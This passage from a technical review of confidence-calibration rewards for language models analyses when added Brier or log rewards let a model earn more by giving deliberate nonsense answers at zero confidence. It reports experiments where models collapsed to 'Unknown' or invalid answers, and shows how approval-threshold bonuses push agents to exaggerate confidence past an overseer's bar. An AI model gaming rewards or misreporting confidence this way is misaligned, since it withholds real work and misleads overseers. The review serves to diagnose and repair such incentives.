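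More extreme reports don't by themselves show overconfidence. In Turtel and colleagues' later comparison of five proper rewards, training also moved many forecasts toward 0, yet calibration error fell under every reward. The DPO study doesn't report a calibration error, so it can't show whether the models trained on rankings became overconfident. Squared and absolute error put any two forecasts in the same order, so ranking by squared error can't limit overconfidence in the way the study suggests.

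Rankings can also make a model underconfident when the pairs being ranked are possible outcomes instead of reports. In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict what happens when a simulated robot arm pushes a cube past an obstacle. The model assigned accurate probabilities to 12 outcomes. A judge then compared pairs of outcomes and preferred the one closer to what had happened. Training on these preferences with the standard Bradley-Terry objective, which predicts the winner from the ratio of the two outcomes' probabilities, moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never occurred in the simulation.

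An outcome that never occurs can still be closer to the real outcome than its opponent is, so it wins some comparisons and gains probability under the Bradley-Terry objective. Adding comparisons didn't reduce this misplaced probability, which was 33 points with 16 comparisons per situation and 38 to 43 points in the runs with 64 or more. Another objective used the same comparisons but calculated how likely each verdict was under the judge's known rule. It left at most about 1 point on impossible or unobserved outcomes in the main tests. The comparisons therefore contained enough information to keep the probabilities accurate, and the error came from the Bradley-Terry objective.

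### Choosing an answer at the time of use

When a developer picks one of several answers at the time of use, training is over and the outcome is still unknown. The choice doesn't change what the model learned to report. But if the developer picks the most confident answer, its confidence may be too high, because the highest of several noisy numbers usually has a large upward error.

This happens even if every confidence is calibrated on its own. Suppose a proposed answer has a 50% chance of being right, and each analysis of it gives a confidence of either 0.8 or 0.2. The chance that an analysis gives 0.8 is 80% if the answer is right and 20% if it is wrong, so an answer that gets 0.8 from a single analysis is right 80% of the time. If we instead run eight independent analyses and keep the highest confidence, a right answer almost always gets at least one 0.8, but so do 83% of wrong answers.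 An answer with a selected confidence of 0.8 is then right only 55% of the time.

The most confident of several different answers may still be a good choice, because real differences in confidence help to identify the better ones. Damani and colleagues tested this on their model trained with correctness plus the Brier reward. They compared three ways of choosing among sampled answers:

- take the answer from the most confident response;
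- take the most common answer;
- add up the confidences behind each answer and take the answer with the largest total.

Damani and colleagues found that accuracy, averaged over seven datasets, rose with more samples under all three methods and was highest with the confidence-weighted vote. The weighted vote also beat methods that used the model's probability of generating each response. Suppose three responses give answer A with confidences of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, and one gives answer B with 0.9. Selecting the most confident response would give B, but A wins the weighted vote by 1.6 to 0.9. If the three confidences in A were 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, B would win the weighted vote, although A would still win a simple majority vote.

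This comparison measured accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the selected confidence is inflated. Damani and colleagues also tested a safer way to combine confidences, in which they sampled several analyses of the same answer and averaged the confidences. Adding analyses reduced the mean squared error only modestly, because the model usually gave similar confidences to the same answer. Averaging avoids the bias toward upward errors that comes from picking the maximum, but it can't remove an error that all the analyses share.

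Selection by confidence can also affect training. In one version of their experiment, Sumit and colleagues fine-tuned the model on only the more confident half of its answers in each round. The model became more overconfident than it did without the filter, though this was a single run. *Beyond Accuracy* (Huang, 2025) found that models also become steadily more overconfident when they repeatedly revise their outputs using their own feedback. Recalibrating the model at every step reduced calibration error more than the other remedies Huang compared.

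## What changes when a score is added to other rewards?

Doubling a proper score does not change the best report if the score is the whole reward. If the score is added to a correctness reward, doubling it can give a deliberately wrong answer a higher expected reward than a real attempt, because the model chooses its answer as well as its confidence. The honest confidence is still optimal for any given answer. Adding a bonus for high stated confidence, however, changes which confidence is optimal.

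### How much weight the Brier reward can have

Suppose a model gives an answer with a stated confidence p, and the reward is the correctness reward plus k times the Brier reward. A right answer then earns 1 - k(1 - p)^2 and a wrong one earns -k·p^2. If the model believes its answer is right with probability q and reports q, it earns on average

q - k·q(1 - q).

The model could instead write nonsense and state a confidence of 0. That response is certain to be wrong, so its confidence is exactly right and it earns 0. A real attempt earns more than 0 only if q is above 1 - 1/k. With k at 1 or less, this holds for any q above 0. With k = 2, it holds only for q above one half. The table gives the average reward for an honest attempt:

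| Belief | Brier alone | Correctness + Brier, k = 1 | Correctness + Brier, k = 2 | Correctness + log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | -0.09 | 0.01 | -0.08 | -0.23 |
| 0.25 | -0.19 | 0.06 | -0.13 | -0.31 |
| 0.5 | -0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | -0.19 |
| 0.75 | -0.19 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With k = 2, the expected reward falls as the belief rises from zero to one quarter, so in that range a slightly worse answer earns more. Between one quarter and one half, a worse answer earns more only if it is sufficiently less likely to be right. At a belief of 0.4, for example, an honest attempt earns -0.08 on average, and a worse answer beats that only if its chance of being right is below 10%.

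Gneiting and Raftery's version of the Brier score is twice as large, so a developer who adds it to a correctness reward of 1 is using k = 2.

Some developers may want a model to give up on questions it will probably get wrong. They can make it give up when its belief is below t by setting k to 1/(1 - t), which is 1.25 for a threshold of 20%. Tan and colleagues give a more general method, but their threshold is the belief at which the expected reward stops falling as belief rises. With a Brier-based reward, a real attempt has a higher expected reward than a nonsense answer only above twice that belief.

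### The theorem and its proof

Damani and colleagues prove that when k = 1, reporting the honest confidence gives the highest expected reward for any answer. They also prove that among answers reported with honest confidences, the one most likely to be right has the highest expected reward.

The first part holds because the correctness reward doesn't depend on the stated confidence. For the second, suppose the model finds an answer that is slightly more likely to be right. It also raises its confidence to match, but by the slope form, a small change to an honest report has no effect on the expected score. What remains is that the model receives the reward for a right answer slightly more often and the reward for a wrong one slightly less often. Better answers therefore earn more as long as, at every honest confidence, a right answer earns more than a wrong one. (The printed proof has a sign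 error and loses the correctness reward in its last line, but the result is correct.)

With the Brier reward, a right answer earns 1 - k + 2kp more than a wrong one. This gap is smallest at p = 0, where it equals 1 - k, so 1 is the largest safe value of k.

With the log reward and a correctness reward of 1, the gap between the total rewards for a right and a wrong answer is 1 + log(p/(1 - p)). This gap falls without limit as p approaches 0, so no finite correctness reward can keep it positive for every p. With a correctness reward of 1, the expected reward falls as the belief rises from 0 to 27%, and a nonsense answer beats a real attempt up to a belief of about 65%. If the report is clipped to between 0.001 and 0.999, a correctness reward of at least 6.9 keeps the gap from turning negative.

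### Every safe reward

Tan and colleagues characterize all the safe rewards of this kind. They consider any two smooth functions of the stated confidence, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. The pair is safe if it is proper and if a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one as the confidence approaches 0. Checking near 0 is enough because, under a proper score, the reward for a right answer never falls as confidence rises, and the reward for a wrong answer never rises.

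The condition in Damani and colleagues' appendix already covers the same rewards. This result is presented as more general than the earlier theorem because the extra reward for being right can vary with confidence, but that variation can count as part of the proper score. The new parts are the single check and a second description of the safe rewards, based on Kalai and colleagues' confidence thresholds.

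In that description, every safe reward is a weighted mix of the threshold rewards that give 0 for abstaining, plus a fixed amount for a right answer and another, no larger, for a wrong one. Nonsense with a confidence of 0 counts as abstaining at every threshold, so it gets 0 from the mix. An honest attempt counts as an answer only at the thresholds where answering does better on average than abstaining, so its average reward can't be lower than that of nonsense.

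The correctness reward plus k times the Brier reward equals k times the safe, equally weighted sum of the two, plus 1 - k points for each right answer. When k = 2, the last term subtracts one point for each right answer.

### Deliberate wrong answers in practice

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with several of these rewards, without dividing by the group's standard deviation. One of their datasets, HotpotQA-Modified, leaves out two paragraphs at random from each question, so some questions lack evidence that the model needs. The table gives accuracy after training on each dataset:

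| Reward | Modified, easy | Modified, medium | Modified, hard | DeepMath, medium | BigMath, hard | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 63% | 43% | 21% | 39% | 32% | 66% |
| Correctness + Brier, k = 1 | 63% | 42% | 20% | 38% | 31% | 65% |
| Correctness + Brier, k = 2 | 53% | 23% | 10% | 0% | 32% | 65% |
| Correctness + log, k = 1 | 20% | 6% | 2% | 0% | 27% | 65% |
| Correctness + log, k = 0.19 | 63% | 42% | 21% | 41% | 31% | 65% |
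| Brier or log alone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

By the end of training with an unsafe reward, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. With k = 2, it lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy HotpotQA-Modified questions and more than half on hard ones, as one would expect if it gave this answer more often on hard questions.

The unsafe rewards did almost no harm on ordinary HotpotQA, perhaps because the model was accurate enough there for attempting questions to be better than giving up. Suppose the model can't tell easy questions from hard ones, so it either attempts them all with the same honest confidence or gives up on them all. Attempting them is then better only if average accuracy is above 50% with k = 2, or above 65% with the log reward. The k = 2 reward did harm on HotpotQA-Modified and DeepMath, where accuracy under the correctness reward averages 42%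 across the three levels of the first and 45% across those of the second. It did no harm on HotpotQA, where that accuracy is 66%, or on BigMath, where it averages 68%. Four datasets are too few to confirm this explanation.

The log reward with a weight of 0.19 is unsafe in theory but did no harm in the experiment. It is unsafe only for confidences below 1/203, and the code allowed none below 1/202. The exploit was therefore impossible, so the result isn't evidence that such incentives have no effect on models.

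Damani and colleagues found a more informative exception in a toy task where a model sees up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and predicts the next draw. The prompt allowed an invalid answer of -1 with a confidence of 0. With correctness plus the log reward, the model gave that answer almost every time, resulting in 0% accuracy and an ECE of 0. When the Brier reward replaced the log reward, accuracy was 34.4%.

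When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on their own version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, the same log reward produced no collapse. Accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the Brier reward. However, they measured accuracy on questions that included all the necessary paragraphs, so a model that gave up only when evidence was missing could still score well.

A model may also fail to find the exploit. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that in this kind of training, a model learns only from the confidences it happens to sample. A model that nearly always states 90% will rarely give a nonsense answer with a confidence of 0, whereas the prompt in the toy task suggested doing so.

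### Is a weight of 1 too high?

With k = 1, a right answer earns 2p more than a wrong one at the same confidence p, whereas under the correctness reward alone it always earns 1 more. If the model reports its confidence honestly, the sum therefore gives it a stronger incentive to be right on questions it answers correctly more than half the time, and a weaker one on harder questions. At a success rate of 5%, the incentive is a tenth as strong as under the correctness reward alone.

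Results from Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, fit this pattern. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems and tested it on five competition-style sets, each time asking for a confidence as well:

| Test | Correctness reward | Correctness + Brier |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 88.0% | 90.2% |
| AMC 2023 | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| AMC 2024 | 58.9% | 60.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 40.0% | 32.8% |
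| AIME 2025 | 28.3% | 24.1% |

The Brier term raised accuracy on the three easier sets and lowered it on the two harder ones. The evidence is weak because each AIME set has only 30 problems, and dividing by the group's standard deviation would cancel much of the effect.

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), which trains agents that use tools, raises a related concern about k = 1. The lowest reward for a right answer and the highest reward for a wrong one are both 0. The paper therefore tries k = 1/3, which gives every right answer at least 2/3 of a point. It also tries a reward that gives right answers at least 1 and wrong answers at most 0, with separate strengths for the two confidence terms. If both terms come from the same proper score, unequal strengths act as an outcome weight and shift the best confidence.

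*Scaling with Confidence* (2026) uses a coarser reward to discourage deliberate errors. On a scale from 1 to 10, a right answer with a confidence above 5 gains a bonus β, and so does a wrong answer with a confidence of 5 or less. The other two combinations lose β. A deliberate error with low confidence still earns β, while a real attempt with a low chance q of being right earns q + β(1 - 2q) on average. Ignoring a third reward based on the question's past accuracy, the attempt is better only if β is below one half. The confidence reward can also only teach the model to report which side of one half its belief is on.

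### Bonuses for high confidence

A bonus for confidence above a bar makes forecasters just below the bar exaggerate. Suppose the code adds 0.04 to the Brier reward whenever the stated confidence is at least 0.8. A model whose belief q is below 0.8 loses (0.8 - q)^2 on average by reporting 0.8 instead of q, so the bonus exceeds this loss whenever q is above 0.6. The model then reports 0.8 for every belief from 0.6 to 0.8, and those beliefs average 0.7 if they are evenly spread. With the log reward, the same bonus causes exaggeration only for beliefs from about 0.68 to 0.8.

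A bonus like this can arise unintentionally. In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) study agents that may act without human approval only if their stated confidence is high enough. If the agent receives the reward for a task only when it is allowed to act alone, reaching that confidence threshold works as a bonus. Suppose the agent always receives the Brier reward, but can earn the correctness reward only by reporting at least 0.8. By their formula, an agent with any belief from about 0.28 to 0.8 will then report 0.8. An overseer who set the threshold to block unreliable actions would allow many that are more likely to fail than succeed.

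Their main theorem concerns agents whose most useful action sometimes has a chance of success below the approval threshold. Such an agent can't always choose the most useful action, report its honest confidence and also get approval. It can do any two of these if a safer action is always available.

Smooth bonuses distort reports too. With the Brier reward, a small bonus shifts the best report by about half the bonus's slope. With the log reward, the shift is about the slope times p(1 - p), so it is largest when p is near one half. At a belief of 0.7, a bonus of 0.1·p raises the best report by 0.05 under the Brier reward but only about 0.02 under the log reward.

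Lovén and colleagues also tested their five predictions by selecting the best of several responses in 540 configurations, and report that all five held. Selecting on a realized score favors extreme reports even without a bonus, so only comparisons between bonus sizes can show what the bonus does.

Adding a bonus for right answers above a confidence threshold keeps honest reporting optimal if wrong answers above it carry a matching penalty. The penalty must make the expected value of the bonus and penalty zero when the probability of being right equals the threshold. For a threshold of 0.8, a bonus of 0.04 needs a penalty of 0.16. These values are the scores in Kalai and colleagues' threshold rule, multiplied by 0.04.

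### Normalizing each reward separately

GRPO normally standardizes the total reward within a group, which rescales correctness and confidence by the same number and leaves k unchanged. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose standardizing each reward separately before adding them, because standardizing the total can hide differences. In a group of two where one rollout earns nothing, the other gets the same advantage whether it earns one reward or two.

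Standardizing the two rewards separately replaces k with the chosen weight times the ratio of the correctness reward's standard deviation to the Brier reward's. This ratio varies from question to question. If every rollout in a group states the same confidence p, the Brier rewards for right and wrong answers differ by |2p - 1|, while the correctness rewards differ by 1. With equal weights, the effective k is 1/|2p - 1|, which is 1.25 at a confidence of 0.9 and 5 at 0.6. Both values are above the safe limit.

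Take a large group in which the model is right 60% of the time and always states a confidence of 0.6. The table compares the advantages if one more rollout gives a deliberately wrong answer:

| Rollout | Sum with k = 1, minus the mean | Each reward standardized, then added |
|---|---|---|
| Right, confidence 0.6 | +0.48 | +1.63 |
| Wrong, confidence 0.6 | -0.72 | -2.45 |
| Deliberately wrong, confidence 0 | -0.36 | +1.22 |

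Honest attempts average 0 in both columns. Separate standardization therefore turns the deliberate error from a loss into a gain, even though the developer started from the safe sum. If every rollout states the same confidence below one half, the two standardized rewards cancel, so a right answer earns the same as a wrong one.

Liu and colleagues tested combinations of rewards, such as one for correct tool calls and one for correct formatting, but didn't test confidence rewards. Their method did better than standardizing the total in all three kinds of task. In the tool-calling task, ordinary GRPO without the division by the standard deviation matched their method's gains in correctness, but the model didn't learn the format. The rewards they tested don't create the incentive described here, because a model can't get a higher formatting reward by making its answers wrong.

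They also recommend giving an easier reward only when a harder one passes a threshold, so that the model can't neglect the harder task. This would be a mistake when the easier reward scores confidence. If the code gives the Brier reward only for right answers, a wrong answer gets the same reward at any confidence, so the best report is always 1.

### Separate rewards for answers and confidences

Ma and colleagues instead apply each reward to a different part of the response. They use the correctness reward to update the reasoning and answer, and a confidence reward to update only the confidence that follows. They standardize each reward separately. The balance k then doesn't affect which answer is best, because the updates to the answer don't include the confidence reward. The relative weight of the two rewards affects only how fast the model learns each part, although both updates still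 change the same network.

This method averaged 60.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.128 over the five mathematics sets. Correctness plus the Brier reward averaged 56.5% and 0.139, so most of the advantage was in accuracy. When Ma and colleagues applied both rewards to the whole response instead, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258.

Their confidence reward is minus the absolute gap between the stated confidence and a target that mixes the group's accuracy with the correctness of the individual answer. With an equal mix and a group accuracy of 70%, the target is 0.85 for a right answer and 0.35 for a wrong one, so a model that believes its answer has a 70% chance of being right does best by reporting 0.85. The reward is therefore not a proper score, and the low ECE doesn't come from a reward that favors honesty. The same separation with a Brier reward might do better.

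Ma and colleagues also argue that a summed reward must involve a conflict, because in an overconfident model the update that raises accuracy opposes the one that improves calibration. Their proof treats accuracy as fixed when differentiating the calibration error, although higher accuracy itself narrows the gap between an overconfident model's average confidence and its accuracy. If accuracy can change and the error is the square of that gap, the same calculation shows that the two updates never oppose each other.

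Damani and colleagues tried the separation with a proper score by taking a model already trained for correctness and training it further on the Brier reward alone. When they applied this reward to the whole response, accuracy fell to 0% and the model gave empty or trivial answers. Applying it only to the uncertainty analysis and the confidence kept accuracy at 62.0%, with an ECE of 0.08 on HotpotQA. Training on the sum of the correctness and Brier rewards from the start gave better calibration, perhaps because the correctness-trained model had lost some of the variety that further training needs.

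*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) removes confidence from the reward. Its method, CREDO, reserves two tokens and uses their relative probability as the confidence. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the answers for correctness, while a calibration loss adjusts the confidence directly, as in regression. The model can learn a good confidence without first having to sample it, and a deliberately wrong answer earns no reward for being well calibrated.

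## How can a reward be checked and repaired?

A developer can find many of these distortions before training by calculating which report maximizes the expected value of the finished reward at each belief. This calculation doesn't need a language model. If it shows a distortion, the developer can change the reward code or, in some cases, correct the reports after training. Some problems remain even with a strictly proper reward, because models don't learn the best report exactly.

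### Plotting the best report against the belief

The check has five steps:

1. Choose a grid of beliefs from 0 to 1, with extra points very close to both ends.
2. List every report the model may give, in the form that the training code reads.
3. Run the real reward code on each report twice, once with y = 1 and once with y = 0. If the code draws random numbers, as with a random pass mark, average over many draws.
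4. For each belief q, weight the two rewards by q and 1 - q and find the report with the highest average.
5. Plot the best report against the belief.

When the best report is plotted against belief, a strictly proper reward gives a diagonal line. A smooth, rising curve away from the diagonal means the reports are distorted but still reveal the beliefs. On a flat stretch, many beliefs lead to the same report. At a jump, no belief leads to the reports in between. With the Brier penalty capped at 0.81, the plot follows the diagonal from 0.19 to 0.81, then jumps to 1 and stays there.

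The plot should show every report that ties for best. Under a correctness reward, all confidences tie at every belief, but most software returns only the first maximum, so the plot would wrongly show 0 as the single best report. The plot also needs extra points near 0 and 1, because a floor of 0.001 under the log reward changes the best report only for beliefs above about 99.73% or below about 0.27%. Questions with three or more outcomes need a separate check.

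It also helps to record how much reward each report loses compared with the honest one. Tan and colleagues draw these losses as a map, with darker shades for larger losses. If the map is pale almost everywhere, the reward is proper but gives little incentive to be accurate.

If the model also chooses its answer, a second plot should show the highest average reward it can get at each belief. This line should never fall as the belief rises, because a fall would reward the model for deliberately giving worse answers.

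### Simulating the steps that depend on the group

The grid can't test standardization, because a rollout's advantage depends on what the other rollouts report. The developer can instead simulate training, replacing the language model with a table that gives a probability for each possible report. Each round samples a group of reports, draws an outcome with probability q, runs the real reward and advantage code, and adjusts the table. Bereket and Leskovec ran a test of this kind with 20 simulated categories. The simulation should cover several beliefs and starting points.

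When a group's reports are tightly clustered, we can work out the result by hand. For example, if a pipeline caps the Brier penalty at 0.81 and then standardizes within the group, the cap has no effect on reports between 0.1 and 0.9. A report one standard deviation above the group's average there has an average advantage of 2q - 1, as before. If all the reports are above 0.9, every rollout gets -0.81 when the event doesn't happen, so all the advantages are 0. The model then learns only from groups where the event happens, and in those groups higher reports get higher rewards. The average advantage becomes q, which is positive for any belief above 0.

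The table shows where a tight cluster of reports ends up:

| Belief | Starting reports | Cap alone | Standardization alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | near 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | near 0.95 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.7 | near 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | near 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.85 | near 0.5 | 0.85 | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, a model that believes 30% ends up reporting 100%. Standardization alone would at least have moved the report below 50%, the correct side for that belief. The cap alone also traps reports, but its push toward 100% weakens as they get closer, whereas standardization keeps the push at full strength.

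This starting point is realistic. Before training, Tan and colleagues' Qwen2.5-3B model averaged 95% confidence on the mathematics dataset BigMath but answered 25% of the questions correctly.

The last row shows why the simulation is useful even for a reward that doesn't depend on the group. Under the cap alone, the best report for a belief of 0.85 is 1, but a tight cluster of reports stops at 0.85 because only reports above about 0.92 score higher than 0.85. A model whose reports vary more would sometimes sample one above 0.92 and could then move to 1.

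### Scoring the best response

Brehmer and Gneiting describe a general repair called properization. Before scoring a report, the code replaces it with the report that would earn the highest average reward for someone who believed the original. The user still sees the original report.

Scoring the best response to a report, instead of the report itself, makes any score proper, provided that a best response always exists. A forecaster who believes q and reports it gets the score of the best response to q, which by definition has the highest average under that belief. Reporting anything else gets them the score of another response, which can at best match that average.

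If a developer multiplies the reward by 9 whenever a rare event happens, a model with a belief of 10% does best by reporting 50%. After properization, the code scores a report of 10% as if it were 50%, so the model can report 10% and still get the highest average reward. For a finite list of reports, the plot from the check already contains the replacements the code needs.

The repaired score is strictly proper if different reports always have different best responses. Brehmer and Gneiting show that this condition holds for versions of the continuous ranked probability score that raise the error to any power above 1. The condition fails for the absolute error on a yes-or-no event, where the best response to every report above one half is 1, and properization then gives the zero-one score.

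A Brier penalty capped at c, with c between 0.5 and 1, is a mixed case. Reports between 1 - c and c are their own best responses. The best response to any report above c is 1, and to any report below 1 - c it is 0. With c = 0.81, the repaired rewards are:

| Report | If the event happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | -0.09 | -0.49 |
| 0.80 | -0.04 | -0.64 |
| 0.82 | 0 | -0.81 |
| 0.99 | 0 | -0.81 |

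A forecaster who believes 0.95 can now report 0.95 without losing anything, but a report of 0.82 earns just as much. The repair makes honesty optimal again, but it can't restore the distinctions the cap removed, because all beliefs above 0.81 lead to the same pair of rewards. With a cap of 0.5 or less, the rewards depend only on which side of one half the belief is on. Removing the cap is a better repair, since the Brier penalty is already at most 1.

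A best response always exists when the list of reports and the rewards are finite, but some other scores have none. In Brehmer and Gneiting's example, the squared error of a numerical forecast is divided by the variance that the forecaster states, so stating a larger variance always lowers the average penalty. If the code limits the variance, the best response always states the maximum, and properization gives a multiple of the ordinary squared error. The repaired score then tests only the forecast's mean.

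Properization doesn't offer a fixed repair for group standardization, because the best response depends on the other rollouts. The simple solution is to remove the division by the group's standard deviation.

### Recalibration after training

Developers can also keep the reward unchanged and correct the reports later. They collect reports on questions with known outcomes, fit a function that maps reports to observed frequencies, and apply it to new reports. This changes the stated confidence but not the answer, as *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) notes.

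*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) describes three common methods for recalibrating reported probabilities. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of each report by a fitted number T. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one fitted number and adds another. Isotonic regression fits the best step function that never decreases.

These methods can exactly undo some of the distortions in earlier sections. A forecaster with the log reward and risk aversion k = 1 reports 0.67 for a belief of 0.8, and temperature scaling with T = 0.5 turns 0.67 back into 0.8. Weighting the reward by 9 when the event happens adds about 2.2 to the log-odds of the best report, and Platt scaling can subtract it. Applying the exponential curve to the Brier reward produces a distortion that isn't linear in log-odds, but isotonic regression can approximate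 the correction if there is enough data.

None of these methods can separate beliefs that lead to the same report. Suppose beliefs of 0.82 and 0.99 are equally common, and a cap makes the model report 1 for both. Recalibration replaces every 1 with about 0.905. The reports are then calibrated, but a reader still can't tell the two kinds of case apart. Raghu and colleagues point out that calibration error doesn't detect this kind of information loss.

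Few published tests seem to apply recalibration to models trained with reinforcement learning. One is *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which applied temperature scaling to a model trained with a correctness reward. On the medical questions in MedQA, the best temperature T was about 47.9. Recalibration narrowed the range of the model's stated confidences from 0.5–1 to about 0.50–0.62. At that temperature, the formula turns a stated 90% into 51%.

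Recalibration didn't help to identify which answers to trust, because the order of the confidences stayed the same. Luo and colleagues note that this holds for any recalibration that preserves the order, as all 22 fitted Platt functions did in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral*. Temperature scaling also can't move a report across one half. If a model's reported confidence is 90% and its answers are right 30% of the time, temperature scaling can lower the report only to about 50%, whereas Platt scaling can lower it to 30%.

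Good average calibration can also hide large errors on particular kinds of question. After training with correctness plus the Brier reward, Tan and colleagues' Qwen2.5-3B model was only 2 percentage points overconfident on BigMath as a whole. Its confidence was 9 points too low on the easy third of the questions and 19 points too high on the hard third.

The model could have made these errors while reporting its beliefs honestly. Tan and colleagues sorted the questions by how often another model had solved them, information Qwen didn't have. An honest model that can't fully tell easy questions from hard ones will show this pattern. Recalibrating on the stated confidence alone can't fix it, because easy and hard questions share the same stated confidence.

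### When overstating and understating cost different amounts

Networks are often miscalibrated even after training with a proper loss, as *Uncertainty Distillation* (2025) points out. A strictly proper reward can still penalize errors in one direction more than in the other.

By the slope form, a forecaster who believes q but reports a higher p loses, on average, the integral of (t - q)·w(t) from q to p. One who reports a lower p loses the integral of (q - t)·w(t) from p to q. Overstating therefore lowers the average reward more than understating by the same amount if w is larger at high thresholds, and less if w is larger at low thresholds.

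Tan and colleagues built a spectrum of rewards on this idea. Their Overconfidence-k rewards have a weight proportional to 1/(1/k + t), which falls as t rises, so overstating confidence lowers the expected reward less than understating it by the same amount. Their Underconfidence-k rewards have a weight proportional to 1/(1/k + 1 - t), which has the opposite effect. A larger k makes the weight more uneven. Correctness plus the Brier reward has a constant weight and is in the middle of the spectrum. The correctness reward is at the overconfident end, and the reward from equally weighted penalty thresholds is at the underconfident end.

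This asymmetry has no effect on a model that always hits its target. But suppose a model believes 0.7 and its reports land 0.2 above or 0.2 below its target equally often. Its best target then depends on which error costs more. The table shows the calculation for several of the rewards:

| Reward | Loss for reporting 0.5 | Loss for reporting 0.9 | Best target with errors of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
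| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.75 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.024 | 0.018 | 0.74 |
| Correctness + Brier | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.70 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.049 | 0.081 | 0.63 |
| Equal thresholds | 0.047 | 0.130 | 0.60 |

All five rewards are strictly proper, yet the best target ranges from 0.60 to 0.75.

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on all four of their datasets, Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA-Modified and DeepMath, and the small Gemma 4 E2B on HotpotQA-Modified. None of the runs divided by the group's standard deviation. The table gives average confidence minus accuracy in percentage points, so positive numbers mean overconfidence. The first four columns are for Qwen2.5-3B, and "Modified" means HotpotQA-Modified:

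| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath | HotpotQA | Modified | Modified, Qwen3 | Modified, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 32 | 57 | 33 | 55 | 38 | 59 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 18 | 8 | 33 | 23 | 33 | 39 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 4 | 1 | 13 | 1 | 21 | 9 |
| Overconfidence-1 | 2 | -3 | 16 | 12 | 14 | 9 |
| Correctness + Brier | 2 | -1 | 12 | 6 | 15 | -6 |
| Underconfidence-1 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 8 | 14 | 9 |
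| Underconfidence-4 | -4 | -4 | 11 | 6 | 16 | 2 |
| Equal thresholds | 1 | -3 | 11 | 5 | 18 | 2 |

The correctness reward and Overconfidence-1000 left the models most overconfident, as Tan and colleagues predicted. The order of the other six rewards is much less clear. For Qwen3-4B, the reward at the underconfident end produced more overconfidence than Overconfidence-1 did.

I doubt asymmetry explains most of the difference between the top two rows and the rest. The correctness reward has no asymmetry, because it doesn't depend on the stated confidence. Overconfidence-1000 penalizes an error of 0.2 only a seventh to a tenth as much as the Brier term does, so a model that starts out overconfident has little incentive to change.

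Tan and colleagues name one exception to the trend, Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where Underconfidence-1 left the model 35 points overconfident, compared with 10 for Overconfidence-1000. They attribute this to badly formatted responses. In the tests, more than half of the responses were invalid after training with the correctness reward, Overconfidence-1 or Underconfidence-1, compared with less than 20% for most of the other rewards. But at the end of training, the models had followed the format at least 90% of the time. They suggest that long responses may have hit the length limit, or that the different sampling temperature in the tests caused the failures.

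The choice of reward can also affect accuracy. On DeepMath, Qwen2.5-3B reached 42% with the correctness reward, 41% with correctness plus the Brier reward and 26% with equal thresholds. Tan and colleagues suggest that heavy penalties for overconfidence favor low-confidence responses early in training. Those responses are correct less often, so the model has fewer correct answers to learn from.

Training can also get stuck far from the honest report. In three of the first runs on HotpotQA-Modified, the average confidence settled near 10% and stayed there for hundreds of steps while accuracy improved. The model often wrote that it was very sure and then gave a confidence of 10, apparently using a scale of 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 100. When Tan and colleagues reran these experiments, the problem mostly went away.

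Tan and colleagues suggest that the misreading earned a higher reward. That is plausible for the Brier term, because the model started with an accuracy of about 28% and an average confidence of about 81%, so a report of 10% was closer to its actual accuracy. But one of the three runs used the correctness reward, which is the same for every confidence, so the explanation can't apply to all three. They recommend checking that the written analysis supports the number.

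### Reporting in whole percentages

Rounding reports to whole percentages barely lowers the expected reward on most questions. The rounded report is at most 0.005 from the belief, so the expected loss under the Brier reward is at most 0.000025. With steps of 10 percentage points, the largest expected loss is 0.0025.

The best allowed report isn't always the one nearest the model's belief. If a model can report only 80% or 90%, then 90% has a higher expected Brier reward whenever the belief is above 85%. The equal-threshold reward penalizes overstating more, so 90% is the better report only when the belief is above 85.6%.

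Tan and colleagues score a stated whole number n as (n + 0.5)/101 to keep log rewards finite at the ends of the scale. A stated 0 then counts as about 0.5% and a stated 100 as about 99.5%.

If a model can report only whole percentages, it does best by stating 0 for a risk it believes is 1 in 500, as it would under the log reward with probabilities floored at 0.001. The model should therefore be able to report fractions of a percent on questions about rare events.
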